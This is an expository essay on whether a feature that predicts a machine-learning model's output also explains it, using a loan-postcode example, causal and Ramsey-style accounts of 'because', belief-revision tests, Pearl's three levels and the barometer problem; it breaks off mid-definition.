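# Whether a feature that predicts a model's output also explains it

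## What it means to say that a feature explains an output

When people ask why a machine-learning model produced a particular output, such as a credit decision or a line of text, the answer usually names a feature of the input, such as the applicant's debts or a word in the prompt. But a feature can predict a model's outputs accurately without playing any part in producing them. Whether such a feature explains the output depends on what an explanation is, and philosophers disagree about that.

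Suppose a lender's model receives each applicant's income, existing debts and missed payments, but not their postcode. It rejects 400 of 500 applicants from a cheap district and 100 of 500 from an expensive one. Someone who knows only the postcodes can guess "rejected" for everyone from the cheap district and "accepted" for everyone from the expensive one, and will be right about 800 of the 1,000 applicants. Without the postcodes, they would be right only about half the time. Does the postcode explain why the model rejected a particular applicant from the cheap district?

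### Predictive features and causal features

A *feature* here is any property of an input, or of a model's internal activity, that someone can measure and relate to the output. The postcode qualifies because it is a property of the person the input describes, even though it is not one of the three facts the model receives. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2020) uses the word about as broadly. In its medical example, a model receives only the pixels of a chest X-ray, while the features of interest are findings a doctor would recognise, such as an effusion (a build-up of fluid). Researchers who study the insides of language models use the word more narrowly, and in different ways. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) lists four uses, from a single artificial neuron to a whole component of a circuit.

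A *predictive feature* is one whose value lets an observer infer the output better than chance, whether or not the model uses it. A *causal feature* is one where changing its value, with the rest of the set-up fixed, changes the output. Finding out whether a feature is causal requires an *intervention*, which means setting a variable to a chosen value from outside and observing what changes. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes the basic kind of intervention as replacing the mechanism that normally produces a variable's value with a constant, which cuts the variable off from everything that used to determine it. For example, if a clerk overwrites the postcode on an applicant's record, the income on the record stays the same, whereas a new applicant with a different postcode would probably have a different income too.

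In the loan case, the clerk could overwrite all 1,000 postcodes and no decision would change. The postcode is a predictive feature but not a causal one. It predicts the decisions because low income both steers people towards the cheap district and leads the model to reject them. Income is a common cause, a factor that produces two others and so makes each predict the other, though neither produces the other. Sani and colleagues draw a similar structure for X-rays. A disease produces two findings, and only one of them affects the pixels that affect the model's output. The other finding will still tend to correlate with that output.

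"The rest of the set-up" means the other influences on the output, excluding the consequences of the change itself. If the cheap district has few jobs, so that moving there lowers a person's income, then where someone lives affects the model's decision through income. The postcode on the form would still have no effect on the decision. Much of the misunderstanding about proxies probably comes from confusing a database entry with the circumstance it records.

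### Three things one might want to explain

Philosophers call the thing to be explained the *explanandum* and the proposed explanation the *explanans*. The question "why was this applicant rejected?" leaves an important part of the explanandum unspecified.

An explanation may cover a single output. If a model rejected an applicant because their income was below its threshold for someone with their debts, stating that can be enough to explain the decision.

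What needs explaining may instead be a pattern of outputs, for instance that rejections are four times as common in one district as in the other. Sani and colleagues choose to explain general patterns of this sort rather than particular events. Postcode is an odd candidate for explaining the pattern across districts, because the difference between districts is what needs explaining. The difference in incomes explains the pattern.

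The thing being explained may also be the fact the output is about, which here is whether the applicant would have repaid the loan. A model can reject someone for reasons that have little to do with whether they would have repaid. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, similarly separates explanation from justification. A justification gives grounds for thinking a decision good, and need not describe how it was reached. A lender who shows that people from the cheap district often default has offered some justification for the rejection but has not described the model.

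The last explanandum involves a different kind of cause. Ray (2022), in *Two Types of Explainability for Machine Learning Models*, distinguishes causes in the features a model uses to make its predictions from causes in the world that make those features predictive. In the loan case, missed payments are a cause of the first type, since the model takes them as input and its output depends on them. Why missed payments are associated with later default is a question about people's finances, which studying the model's code will not answer.

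*Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (2024) contrasts the use of postcodes by an insurer that prices flood cover and a university that selects students. The insurer has good reason to use postcodes, because they carry information about terrain and past flooding. In admissions, a postcode has no bearing on merit and probably acts as a stand-in for race or social class. If both models used the postcode in the same way, inspecting their workings would reveal the same internal cause, even though the postcode is informative for different reasons. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, warn against the common mistake of assuming that tools which show what a model relies on also show what a decision maker should change to get a different result in the world. For example, a model may rely on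 the number of credit cards a person holds, but cancelling one does not necessarily make that person more likely to repay.

### Two answers about the postcode

On a Ramsey-style account, named after the philosopher Frank Ramsey, a person who believes that the applicant has this postcode and that the model rejected the application first suspends both beliefs. They then suppose that the applicant has the postcode. If they can infer the rejection from this supposition and their remaining beliefs, the postcode explains the rejection.

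On a causal account, a feature explains a model's output only if changing the feature would change the output. An applicant's postcode may predict rejections well, but it doesn't explain a rejection if the model would have rejected the same application with a different postcode.

*On the Ramsey Test Analysis of 'Because'* (Andreas and Günther, 2018) gives a precise version of the Ramsey-style test. The paper is about the word "because" in everyday and scientific talk and doesn't discuss AI models, so the example here extends its test. If the loan model rejected every applicant from the cheap district, an observer who believed this as a general rule could suspend belief in an applicant's postcode and rejection, then suppose the postcode and infer the rejection from the rule, so the postcode would pass the test. With the original figures it fails, at least on a strict reading, because the test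 requires the remaining beliefs to entail the conclusion, and a rejection rate of four in five doesn't entail that a particular applicant was rejected. Even this test therefore requires more than prediction better than chance, but a sufficiently reliable regularity satisfies it, whether or not the model has any access to the feature.

The causal answer comes mainly from the philosopher James Woodward. As Sani and colleagues state his criterion, one variable helps explain another if, under suitable background conditions, some intervention on the first changes the distribution of the second. Geiger and colleagues take a similar view of computational systems, where explaining something means identifying what makes a difference to it and being able to say what would happen if things were different. The postcode fails this test in both the original case and the starker one.

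The Ramsey-style account treats explanation as a relation among someone's beliefs, whereas the causal account treats it as a relation in the model and its surroundings. On the Ramsey-style account, two people who know different things can therefore correctly give different explanations of the same rejection. On the causal account, whether an explanation is correct doesn't depend on what anyone believes. The Ramsey-style account describes fairly well how people use "because", since a speaker who offers a reason is usually trying to give the listener something from which the conclusion follows. It seems much less suited to settling a dispute about what a particular program did.

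Machine-learning researchers make a similar distinction. The textbook chapter *Interpretability* gives two definitions of its subject. The first, taken from Miller, is the degree to which a human can understand the cause of a decision. The second is the degree to which a human can consistently predict the model's result. Someone who knows the postcodes does fairly well by the second definition, but still doesn't understand the cause of the decision, as the first requires.

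### Forecasting a model, repairing it and contesting its decision

The meaning of "explanation" matters because people act on the explanations they ask for. In *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, Yao (2021) points out that developers want to debug a model, while the people it affects want to know whether it treated them fairly. Yao argues that "explanation" covers several things that need different standards. Yao classifies explanations by where each would let someone intervene, so this pluralism is about causes and does not support the view that predicting an output is enough to explain it.

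A broker who wants to forecast how many of next month's applications will fail may need only the applicants' postcodes, and doesn't have to know why they predict the result. The forecast depends on the link between postcode and income, so if well-paid people move into the cheap district, it will go wrong even though the model hasn't changed.

Repairing the model requires more than a feature that predicts its output. A developer who wants fewer mistaken rejections in the cheap district cannot remove the postcode, because the model never used it as an input. The developer has to find out which of the three inputs produces the mistakes and change how the model handles it.

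An applicant who wants to contest a decision needs to know what the lender's system did, and credit law largely reflects this. In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on notices of denial, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons a lender gives to accurately describe the factors it "actually considered or scored". The lender must disclose such a factor even when its relation to creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant (the commentary's example is the age of a car). "Your postcode" would therefore be an improper reason in the loan case, even though the postcode predicts the outcome. This standard is weaker than the causal account. A lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and may pick as its reasons the scored factors on which the applicant fell furthest below average. It does not have to check that a better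 value on any one of them would have reversed the decision.

European law goes further. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment, and the dispute reached the EU's highest court. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment, the company responsible must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm would not meet this requirement. The court added that it could be appropriate to tell the customer the extent to which different data would have changed the result.

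A feature that only predicts a model's output can still be central to a complaint about a pattern of decisions. The "effects test" formerly in US credit regulation prohibited practices that were neutral on their face but did disproportionate harm (Venable, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). A complainant could start from the fact that race predicted rejection, without showing that race was among the model's inputs. The CFPB removed the test in a final rule effective 21 July 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule*, the bureau holds that the credit statute, unlike the Fair Housing Act, never permitted such tests; a former senior CFPB official called the change an invitation to discriminate and thought that courts might reject it.

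### Three levels of question

Each of these purposes requires a different kind of evidence. The standard classification comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018).

| Level | Pearl's example | The loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Association (seeing) | What does a symptom tell me about a disease? | How often does the model reject people with this postcode? |
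| Intervention (doing) | If I take aspirin, will my headache go away? | If the lender overwrote every postcode, would the rejection rate change? |
| Counterfactual (imagining) | Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? | Would the model have accepted this applicant, had the income been higher? |

Pearl's notation distinguishes the probability of rejection when a postcode is observed from the probability when it is set. The model rejects 400 of the 500 applicants who have the cheap district's postcode, so P(rejection | cheap) is 0.8. If someone sets every applicant's postcode to the cheap district, the model still rejects the same 500 people out of 1,000, so P(rejection | do(cheap)) is 0.5. Setting every postcode to the expensive district also gives 0.5, although the observed rate there is 0.2.

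Answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. For example, a different model that did take postcodes as input could have produced the same 400 and 100 rejections, so an auditor cannot tell from the lender's records alone which of the two models the lender has. The auditor could find out by intervening. Counterfactual questions are harder still, because they are about what would have happened in a case that has already gone one way. In Pearl's example of a drug trial, researchers cannot go back and see how the patients who took the drug would have fared without it.

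This is easier with models than with patients. If the lender's model always gives the same output for the same input, an auditor can rerun the rejected application with a higher income and see whether the decision changes. Geiger and colleagues remark that researchers' ability to observe and experiment on artificial networks is limited only by how much computation their tools require. This approach works well for a named input such as income, but less well for a concept inside a large language model. There, a researcher has to decide what to hold fixed while changing the concept, and, as Joshi and colleagues note, overwriting internal activity can also alter how the rest of the network processes it.

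Joshi and colleagues apply the three levels to a model that refuses harmful requests. If a pattern of internal activity correlates with refusals, a researcher may conclude that refusal can be predicted from that part of the model, but not that the model computes refusal there. If changing the activity changes how often the model refuses, the researcher has shown an effect on the prompts tested, but has not yet proved that this activity is the one mechanism responsible. At the counterfactual level, the researcher takes a single prompt on which the model complied and asks what change to its internal activity would have made it refuse.

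In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers on the internal workings of models, Joshi and colleagues found that about half the claims could be read as asserting something at a higher level than the evidence behind them. The figure depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which some authors may intend more modestly than it sounds. Joshi and colleagues attribute the result to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings.

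## A tower and its shadow: explaining by restoring a suspended belief

Philosophers arrived at the Ramsey-style test after several simpler tests of explanation had failed. In this test, a person suspends two beliefs and checks whether supposing one restores the other. The standard example is a tower that casts a shadow. Nearly everyone agrees that the tower explains the shadow and not the other way around, so a test of explanation ought at least to get that right.

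### Ramsey on "if" and "because"

The account goes back to a footnote in an essay that Ramsey wrote in 1929, published in *The Foundations of Mathematics* (Ramsey, 1931). He imagined two people arguing over "If p, will q?" when neither knows whether p is true. They are "adding p hypothetically to their stock of knowledge" and arguing about q on that basis. If one of them is certain that p is false, the question can only be about what follows from certain laws or hypotheses.

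Ramsey's essay gives the example of a man who doesn't eat a cake because he thinks it will make him ill. A second person thinks he is mistaken. Afterwards both agree that he didn't eat it and wasn't ill, so they don't disagree about any fact. If "he will be ill if he eats it" meant only "either he does not eat it or he is ill", it would be true simply because he didn't eat the cake. Ramsey concluded that the two people differ in the general rules by which they form expectations. Günther and Sisti (2022) point out in *Ramsey’s conditionals* that there are two ways to differ. The second person may hold the opposite rule, that such cakes do no harm, or may have no rule on the matter and so infer neither outcome.

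For Ramsey, "if p then q" generally means that one can infer q from p with the help of facts and laws that the context supplies. "Because" is "merely a variant on if", used when the speaker knows that p is true. Together, these remarks amount to a rough theory of explanation, in which a person may say "q because p" if they believe p and can infer q from p using their other beliefs.

The footnote also mentions degrees of belief in q given p, which suggests a theory built on probability instead of inference. Günther and Sisti see a tension here. The usual definition of the probability of q given p divides by the probability of p, so it gives no value when p has probability zero. But people can still infer what follows from something they are sure is false. The main attempts to turn Ramsey's remark about "because" into an exact test have relied on inference.

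### Munich and Lund

Peter Gärdenfors, a Swedish philosopher, gave the footnote a formal version in work that began in 1978. It uses belief revision theory, which describes how a rational person's beliefs should change. In the theory's classic form, K stands for everything the person believes, including everything that follows logically from their other beliefs. Three operations change K:

- Expansion, K + a, adds the belief a and whatever then follows, even if the result is a contradiction.
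- Contraction, K − a, gives up a, and as little else as possible, so that a no longer follows from what remains.
- Revision, K ∗ a, adds a while keeping the beliefs consistent. The person first gives up not-a, if they believed it, and then adds a.

On Gärdenfors's test, a person accepts "if a, then c" exactly when c is in K ∗ a. This works reasonably well for someone unsure about a. But someone who says "c because a" already believes both a and c. Adding a to their beliefs changes nothing, so K ∗ a is just K. Since K contains c, the conditional passes the test even if a has nothing to do with c.

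Andreas and Günther illustrate the result with an example. Anyone who knows that Munich is in Germany and Lund is in Sweden would have to accept that Lund is in Sweden because Munich is in Germany, and also the reverse. Any two beliefs a person holds would explain each other.

### Rott's repair

The German philosopher Hans Rott diagnosed this flaw in 1986 and proposed that the person give up c before supposing a. If c then returns, the supposition must have helped to bring it back. Rott also allowed a second route, on which a counts as a reason for c if supposing that a is false leads to the conclusion that c is false. As Andreas and Günther set it out, "c because a" is acceptable when the person believes both and at least one of these holds:

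- c is in (K − c) ∗ a
- not-c is in (K − c) ∗ not-a

Believing two things no longer guarantees that one explains the other. Unfortunately the shadow can still explain the tower.

The easiest way to see this is to replace K with a belief base, a finite list of the beliefs a person explicitly holds. Everything else they believe follows from the list. Andreas and Günther divide the list into generalisations and particular facts, and assume that a person who has to give something up will sacrifice facts before generalisations. For the tower, the list has four entries:

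- There is a tower.
- The sun is shining.
- There is a shadow.
- If there is a tower and the sun is shining, there is a shadow.

To find out whether the shadow explains the tower, the person suspends the belief that there is a tower. They keep the other three entries on the list, since these don't imply a tower. They then suppose that there is no shadow. Since the sun is shining and a tower in the sun would cast a shadow, they conclude that there is no tower. This satisfies the second of Rott's conditions, and the person has to say that there is a tower because there is a shadow.

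On this list, Rott's test also gives the wrong answer in the other direction. To test whether the tower explains the shadow, the person stops believing in the shadow. The tower, the sun and the law together imply the shadow, so the person must also give up at least one of them. The law ranks above the two facts, and neither fact ranks above the other, so the person gives up both facts. If they then suppose that the tower exists, no shadow follows, because they no longer believe that the sun is shining. Supposing that there is no tower doesn't rule out a shadow either, so by this test the tower doesn't explain the shadow.

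With the classic, logically closed K, the outcome depends on how firmly the person holds each belief. Andreas and Günther show that if the person believes in the tower and the shadow equally firmly, each explains the other. Assuming that people are less sure of towers than of shadows would give the right answer, but there is no good reason to assume that.

Rott knew about the problem. In 1986 he admitted that he had no satisfactory account of the "because" that reports an asymmetric causal relation in the world, and he set out to analyse the "because" that gives a reason. A shadow may well be a reason to believe there is a tower. The tests that followed were for something narrower.

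### Suspending both beliefs

Andreas and Günther changed the first step. The person gives up both a and c, then supposes a and checks whether c follows. In symbols, c must be in (K − (a or c)) ∗ a. Giving up "a or c" means giving up both, since anyone who believed either one would be committed to "a or c". The person never has to suppose that a is false.

Contraction also needs an exact definition, because a person may be able to give up a belief in several ways. The person considers every sublist that no longer implies the unwanted belief but would imply it again if they restored any one of the removed entries. Among these, they prefer sublists that give up facts rather than generalisations. If several sublists are equally good, they keep only the entries that appear in all of those sublists.

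For the tower there is just one such sublist, containing the sun and the law.

| Step | Does the tower explain the shadow? | Does the shadow explain the tower? |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend both beliefs | Sun and law remain | Sun and law remain |
| Make the supposition | Add the tower | Add the shadow |
| See what follows | There is a shadow | Nothing about a tower |
| Verdict | Yes | No |

The second column is "no" because other things cast shadows. One might object that only that tower could cast a shadow of that shape. Andreas and Günther reply that in many cases nobody can infer the cause from the effect. Suppose someone sees a man take arsenic and then sees him die. After suspending both beliefs, they can infer the death from the arsenic but not the arsenic from the death, since people die of many things.

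This reply is fair up to a point, but it also shows that the asymmetry comes from the rules the person happens to hold. The test gives the right answer about the tower because the person has a rule for inferring shadows from towers and none for inferring towers from shadows, and not because the test takes into account that towers produce shadows.

### Why the test needs a list

Replacing K with a list made Rott's test easier to follow. Andreas and Günther's test requires a list, because the test fails completely on logically closed sets of beliefs.

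Someone who believes that there is a tower is committed to whatever follows logically from that belief, including "either there is a tower or there is no shadow". This is logically equivalent to "if there is a shadow, there is a tower". A set of beliefs closed under logical consequence contains this conditional just because it contains the belief that there is a tower, whatever the person thinks about shadows.

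The conditional survives when the person suspends belief in the tower because the classic theory includes a principle called recovery. Someone who gives up a belief and then adds it back must regain everything they lost. So when the person gives up "tower or shadow", they must keep the conditional "if there is a tower or a shadow, there is a tower". Otherwise, adding "tower or shadow" back would not restore belief in the tower. Supposing the shadow then implies "tower or shadow", which together with the conditional implies the tower, so the shadow explains the tower on this account.

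The argument works equally well for Munich and Lund because it doesn't depend on anything about towers. So on closed sets, any two accepted beliefs explain each other under the new test, which is the same flaw Gärdenfors's test has.

The unwanted conditional has no entry of its own on a list. It followed from the entry for the tower, so removing that entry removes the conditional too. If the list contains only the two facts about Munich and Lund, suspending both leaves nothing, and supposing one does not bring back the other.

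Another reason to prefer lists is that a logically closed set is infinite, and no person or computer can store infinitely many beliefs. Günther (2018), in *Learning, Conditionals, Causation*, also calls belief bases a less idealised model, because they separate the beliefs someone explicitly holds from those that follow from them. Many logicians doubted recovery anyway.

The drawback is that the way a person writes down their beliefs now matters. A list with the separate entries p and q implies the same things as a list with the single entry "p and q". But if the person gives up p, the first list still contains q, while the second is empty. Andreas and Günther accept this because a person might hold two beliefs only together.

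The consequence is harder to accept for explanation. Suppose two people both have the four entries about the tower, and the second also has the entry "if there is a shadow, there is a tower". The extra entry already follows from the tower, so the two lists imply the same things and the two people would give the same answer to any question of fact. Yet for the second person the extra entry remains after the suspension, and the shadow explains the tower. Andreas and Günther suggest that requiring every entry to take a standard form could limit the influence of wording, but both lists would meet that requirement.

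One could defend the verdict by saying that only the second person treats shadows as a guide to towers. That seems right as a description of how the two reason, but it makes it hard to regard the result as a discovery about the tower.

### A fire with two sufficient causes

Andreas and Günther also found a case where this version of their test fails. A lit match falls in a forest, and lightning strikes the forest too. Either could start a fire on its own if there is oxygen. The person's list contains two laws, "match and oxygen imply fire" and "lightning and oxygen imply fire", and four facts: match, lightning, oxygen and fire.

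Most people would accept that there is a fire because of the lightning. To run the test, the person gives up their beliefs in the lightning and the fire. But the match and the oxygen together still imply a fire, so the person has to give up one of those beliefs too. Nothing favours the match over the oxygen, so the person gives up both and keeps only the laws. If they then restore the belief in the lightning, a fire no longer follows, because they no longer believe there is oxygen. The match fails for the same reason, so by this test neither the lightning nor the match explains the fire, although either could have started it.

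The trouble arises because two sufficient causes both need the same background condition. If the laws didn't mention oxygen, the person would give up only their beliefs in the match, the lightning and the fire, and supposing the lightning would restore the belief in the fire.

The repair is to let the person set some facts aside before the test begins. Now a explains c if a passes the original test after the person gives up some set of particular facts, which may be empty. In the forest example, the person first sets aside the match, then suspends belief in the lightning and the fire, which leaves the oxygen and the two laws. Supposing the lightning now restores the belief in the fire. The match passes in the same way if the person starts by setting aside the lightning. Andreas and Günther compare this to a common strategy in theories of causation, which is to isolate one route from cause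 to effect and ignore others that run alongside it.

They prove that the revised test is equivalent to a simple definition. One particular fact, a, inferentially explains another, c, for a given person when:

1. The person believes both a and c.
2. There are some generalisations G and some particular facts L, all of which the person believes.
3. c follows from G, L and a together.
4. c does not follow from G and L alone.

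In other words, a is an indispensable premise in some argument for c, and the person believes all of that argument's premises. In the lightning example, G contains the two laws and L contains only the oxygen.

This standard is much more lenient than it may look, because the fourth condition concerns only the premises chosen for the argument. In the forest fire example, it doesn't matter that c also follows from other things the person believes, such as the match. Any argument from believed premises is enough, as long as it needs a.

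### When each belief explains the other

Andreas and Günther concede that their "because" is not strictly asymmetric. If a person can derive c from a and also derive a from c, each explains the other.

Such cases are not rare. The tower example was originally about lengths, and the version with only a tower and a shadow simplifies it. If the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a 30-metre tower casts a 30-metre shadow on level ground. Someone who knows the geometry can just as easily work out the tower's height from the shadow's length. For that person, the shadow's length explains the tower's height, which is the conclusion the example was meant to rule out.

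Lightning and thunder are a similar case. Andreas and Günther object to Rott's analysis because it implies that someone who believes lightning brings thunder must say that there is lightning because there is thunder. Their own test avoids this if the person holds only that rule. But most people also believe that there is no thunder without lightning. With both rules on the list, supposing that there is thunder restores the belief in lightning, so the objection applies to their test too.

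The account has a different problem with absences, which the paper does not discuss. Suppose a person looking at an empty, sunlit field believes that the sun is shining and that there is no tower and no shadow, and holds the same law as before. They suspend the two negative beliefs and then suppose that there is no shadow. Since a tower in the sun would cast one, it follows that there is no tower. If they suppose instead that there is no tower, nothing follows about shadows. On this account, then, the absence of a shadow explains the absence of a tower, and not the other way round. This repeats the original mistake, because the law "tower and sun imply shadow" is logically equivalent to "sun and no shadow imply no tower", and a person can reason in whichever direction the facts allow.

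Andreas and Günther consider adding a clause on which a explains c only if c does not also explain a. They hesitate because this would exclude relations that rest on definitions or mathematical laws, and because they aren't sure that every explanation runs in only one direction. The clause would also work poorly for lengths and thunder, where it would remove the good explanation along with the bad one, since both pass the test. It would leave the bad explanation in place in the empty field case, where only that explanation passes.

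Ramsey had already noticed the asymmetry, remarking that "no one would say that the cause existed because of the effect". He traced it to how people deliberate. When deciding what to do, they regard their present choice as making no difference to the past, and they work out its consequences forward in time. One could add a condition about time to the inferential test. Andreas and Günther call the requirement that causes precede their effects promising, but they leave causation for later work.

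### Requiring a difference

Rott returned to the subject almost four decades after the first paper, with the philosopher Eric Raidl. Raidl and Rott (2023), in *Towards a logic for ‘because’*, start from the idea that an explanation has to make a difference to what it explains. A person accepts "C because A" when four conditions hold:

1. Supposing A, they believe C.
2. Supposing that A is false, they do not believe C.
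3. They believe A.
4. They believe C.

The second condition usually decides the outcome, because a person who already believes both A and C will normally meet the first. To decide what they would believe if A were false, the person ranks possible situations by how plausible they seem and looks at the most plausible ones in which A is false.

Raidl and Rott give the example of a customer who pays an extra fee for express post. It sounds fine to say "because you paid the fee, your letter will be delivered by express", but odd to say "because you paid the fee, your letter will be delivered", since the letter would have arrived anyway. Their second condition accounts for this difference, but the inferential definition doesn't, at least for someone who believes that the fee secures express service and that express letters get delivered. That person has an argument from the fee to the delivery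 in which the fee is an indispensable premise, even though ordinary letters get delivered too.

If the person imagines that the tower is gone, the most plausible situation is a sunny patch of ground with no shadow, so the tower explains the shadow. If they imagine that the shadow is gone, the result depends on whether they would sooner give up their belief in the sun or in the tower. Clouds are common and towers rarely vanish, so a sensible person would probably conclude that the sun was behind a cloud and still believe in the tower. In that case the shadow doesn't explain the tower. But someone who found a missing tower just as plausible as a missing sun would stop being sure of the tower, and for them the shadow would explain the tower.

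Raidl and Rott accept that two facts can explain each other, and say that such cases are abundant on their account. In one of their examples, a married couple, Pam and Quentin, are invited to two parties, and a friend believes that both went to Frieda's. If that is wrong, the friend finds it equally plausible that both went to the other party, that only Pam did, or that only Quentin did. The friend must then accept that Pam went to Frieda's because Quentin did and that Quentin went because Pam did. Raidl and Rott admit this may seem strange but suggest it may be the right result for a couple.

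Replacing inference with probability would make this worse. Raidl and Rott describe the philosopher Igor Douven's proposal about conditionals, which says roughly that A supports C if C is highly probable given A and more probable than it would otherwise be. Whenever A makes C more probable, C also makes A more probable. The loan figures illustrate this, though they aren't Douven's example. The cheap postcode raises the probability of rejection from 0.5 to 0.8, and rejection also raises the probability of the cheap postcode from 0.5 to 0.8.

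The two accounts of "because" disagree most sharply about cases like the forest fire. Raidl and Rott discuss two soldiers in a firing squad, Pam and Quinn, who both shoot a prisoner named Ron. Either shot alone would have killed him. If Pam had not fired, Ron would still have died, so on one account he did not die because Pam fired. The same is true of Quinn's shot. Nor did he die because both fired, since one shot was enough. He died because at least one of them fired. Raidl and Rott find this result satisfying, although they note that many writers on causation and law regard each shot as a cause. They conclude that a cause of this kind does not provide an explanation. Under the inferential definition, each shot does explain the death.

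Neither side seems simply wrong. A judge who wants to know what each soldier contributed has some reason to prefer the inferential verdict, but someone who wants to know what would have kept Ron alive needs the other verdict, because stopping a single soldier would not have saved him.

A second example is more awkward for both. Pam and Quentin throw stones at a bottle. Pam's stone breaks it, and Quentin's arrives a moment later and would have broken it otherwise. Pam's throw seems to explain why the bottle broke. But the bottle would have broken without it, so on the most straightforward ranking of possibilities, neither throw passes the difference-making test. Raidl and Rott acknowledge this and can get the intuitive answer by changing the ranking, for instance by supposing that Quentin might not have thrown if Pam hadn't, but they doubt that such a ranking matches how people see the situation.

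The inferential definition errs in the other direction. If the person's only relevant rule is that a well-aimed stone breaks a bottle, they can infer the breakage from either throw. Quentin's throw then counts as explaining why the bottle broke, even though his stone never touched it. A more detailed rule avoids this. If the person believes that Quentin's stone breaks the bottle only if the bottle is still standing when the stone arrives, they cannot infer the breakage from his throw, because they know the bottle was no longer standing. Günther later built a theory of causation on the same test, partly to deal with cases of this kind. But a person can write the more detailed rule only if they already know something about how the bottle broke.

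## A falling barometer: reasons to believe and reasons why

A drop in air pressure lowers a barometer's reading and often brings a storm. The falling reading therefore predicts the storm without helping to cause it, and turning the needle by hand would not change the weather. Philosophers of science have long used this example to distinguish prediction from explanation. It has the same structure as the loan case, with low pressure in the role of income.

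On the Ramsey-style test, whether a falling barometer explains a storm depends on which rules a person holds. Suppose someone believes that the pressure is low, that the barometer has fallen and that there is a storm. They also hold two rules, "if the pressure is low, the barometer falls" and "if the pressure is low, there is a storm". Real weather is less reliable, but the test needs rules without exceptions. The person suspends their beliefs in the fall and the storm, and must also suspend their belief in the low pressure, since it implies both. If they then suppose that the barometer has fallen, they can't infer a storm, because neither rule has the barometer's fall as its condition, so the barometer correctly fails the test.

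But people buy barometers because they believe a further rule, that a storm follows when the barometer falls. With this rule on the list, supposing that the barometer fell immediately restores the belief that there is a storm, so the person has to say that there is a storm because the barometer fell. The result is the same if they believe instead that the barometer falls only when the pressure is low, because they can then reason from the barometer to the pressure and from the pressure to the storm.

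Using a list of beliefs instead of a logically closed set doesn't help here, because the rule about barometers is a sincere and well-founded belief and so stays on the list. The list stopped the shadow from explaining the tower by removing a conditional that the person held only as a by-product of logic.

### Hempel's thesis

The philosopher Carl Hempel faced the same difficulty. In 1948 he and Paul Oppenheim argued that to explain an event is to deduce it from laws and particular facts. The same deduction could have predicted the event if someone had made it beforehand. On this view explanation and prediction have the same structure, and differ only in whether the person already knows that the event has happened. Andreas and Günther's inferential definition of "because" is closely related, since it also requires a deduction from generalisations and facts.

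Critics offered counterexamples to the thesis in both directions. Michael Scriven pointed out that only people with untreated syphilis develop paresis, a late form of the disease, and that most of them never do. A patient's syphilis therefore explains the paresis, though no doctor could have predicted the paresis from it. The barometer is a counterexample in the other direction, since its fall predicts a storm but doesn't explain it.

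By 1965 Hempel firmly defended only half of the thesis, the claim that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction. He left open whether every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation. His example was Koplik spots, small white spots inside the cheeks that appear before the other signs of measles. Hempel suggested that people who hesitate to say the spots explain the later symptoms may doubt that the full disease always follows. Injecting a little of the virus into the cheek, for instance, might produce the spots alone.

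One can defend the thesis against the barometer example in the same way. "When the barometer falls, a storm follows" isn't strictly a law, since someone could put the barometer in a jar and pump out some air. But this defence concedes a good deal, because it tests the rule by imagining an intervention on the barometer. A critic can also easily get around it by restricting the rule to barometers that nobody has tampered with. Even if that rule has no exceptions, the barometer still doesn't explain the storm.

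J. L. Mackie ran into the same trouble when he tried to define causes by regularities. Factory hooters in Manchester sound at five o'clock, and a moment later workers in London go home. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) recounts, Mackie saw that the hooters, combined with other conditions, are sufficient for the Londoners to leave. One such condition is that nothing has set the hooters off at another time of day. On his theory the hooters therefore counted as a cause. Mackie concluded that the theory was at best incomplete and needed a notion of causal priority. Roughly, someone could have prevented the effect by preventing the cause, but silencing the hooters would not keep anyone at work in London. Cases like this were a major reason regularity theories fell out of favour.

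### Two uses of "because"

It makes sense to say in the morning, "There will be a storm, because the barometer is falling", but it would be strange to say in the evening, "There was a storm because the barometer fell", as though the fall had caused the storm. Rott called the first use of "because" "informative", since it gives a reason for believing something, and the second "causal".

Rott conjectured that the informative "because" is more common and more general than the causal one. The causal "because" would then be a special case, defined by adding "a few non-epistemic conditions", meaning conditions on the world rather than on anyone's beliefs. Andreas and Günther wanted to analyse a "because" that runs in one direction only, but they didn't want to rule out the other use. They would normally reject "we often play football because we sometimes get injured", but someone who infers from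 a friend's bruises that the friend often plays football could say something very similar.

The informative "because" explains a belief, which is different from explaining a fact. Chajewska and Halpern, two computer scientists who wanted diagnostic programs to explain their conclusions to users, draw this distinction in *Defining Explanation in Probabilistic Systems* (1997). Seeing wet grass this morning can explain why someone believes it rained last night, but wet grass doesn't explain why it rains. Similarly, a symptom can explain why a doctor believes that David has a certain disease, but not why David has it.

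The informative "because" causally explains a belief, since seeing the wet grass made the person believe it had rained. People go wrong when they switch, without noticing, from explaining the belief to explaining the event itself. The barometer explains why a sailor expects a storm, and the postcode explains why a broker expects a rejection. Explaining these expectations does not explain the storm or the model's decision.

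### Raising the probability of a storm

Gärdenfors, who gave the Ramsey test its first exact form, also proposed a theory of explanation in *Knowledge in Flux* (1988). The theory uses probabilities, so it doesn't need exceptionless rules. It starts from the idea that people ask for an explanation when they know something they would not have expected. To measure how unexpected a fact was, a person gives up their belief in it, and as little else as possible, and looks at the probability they would then assign to it. An explanation should raise that probability.

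As Chajewska and Halpern set it out, X explains E, for a person who knows E, when two conditions hold:

1. Pr⁻(E | X) > Pr⁻(E), where Pr⁻ stands for the person's probabilities after giving up E.
2. Pr(X) < 1, so the person doesn't already know X.

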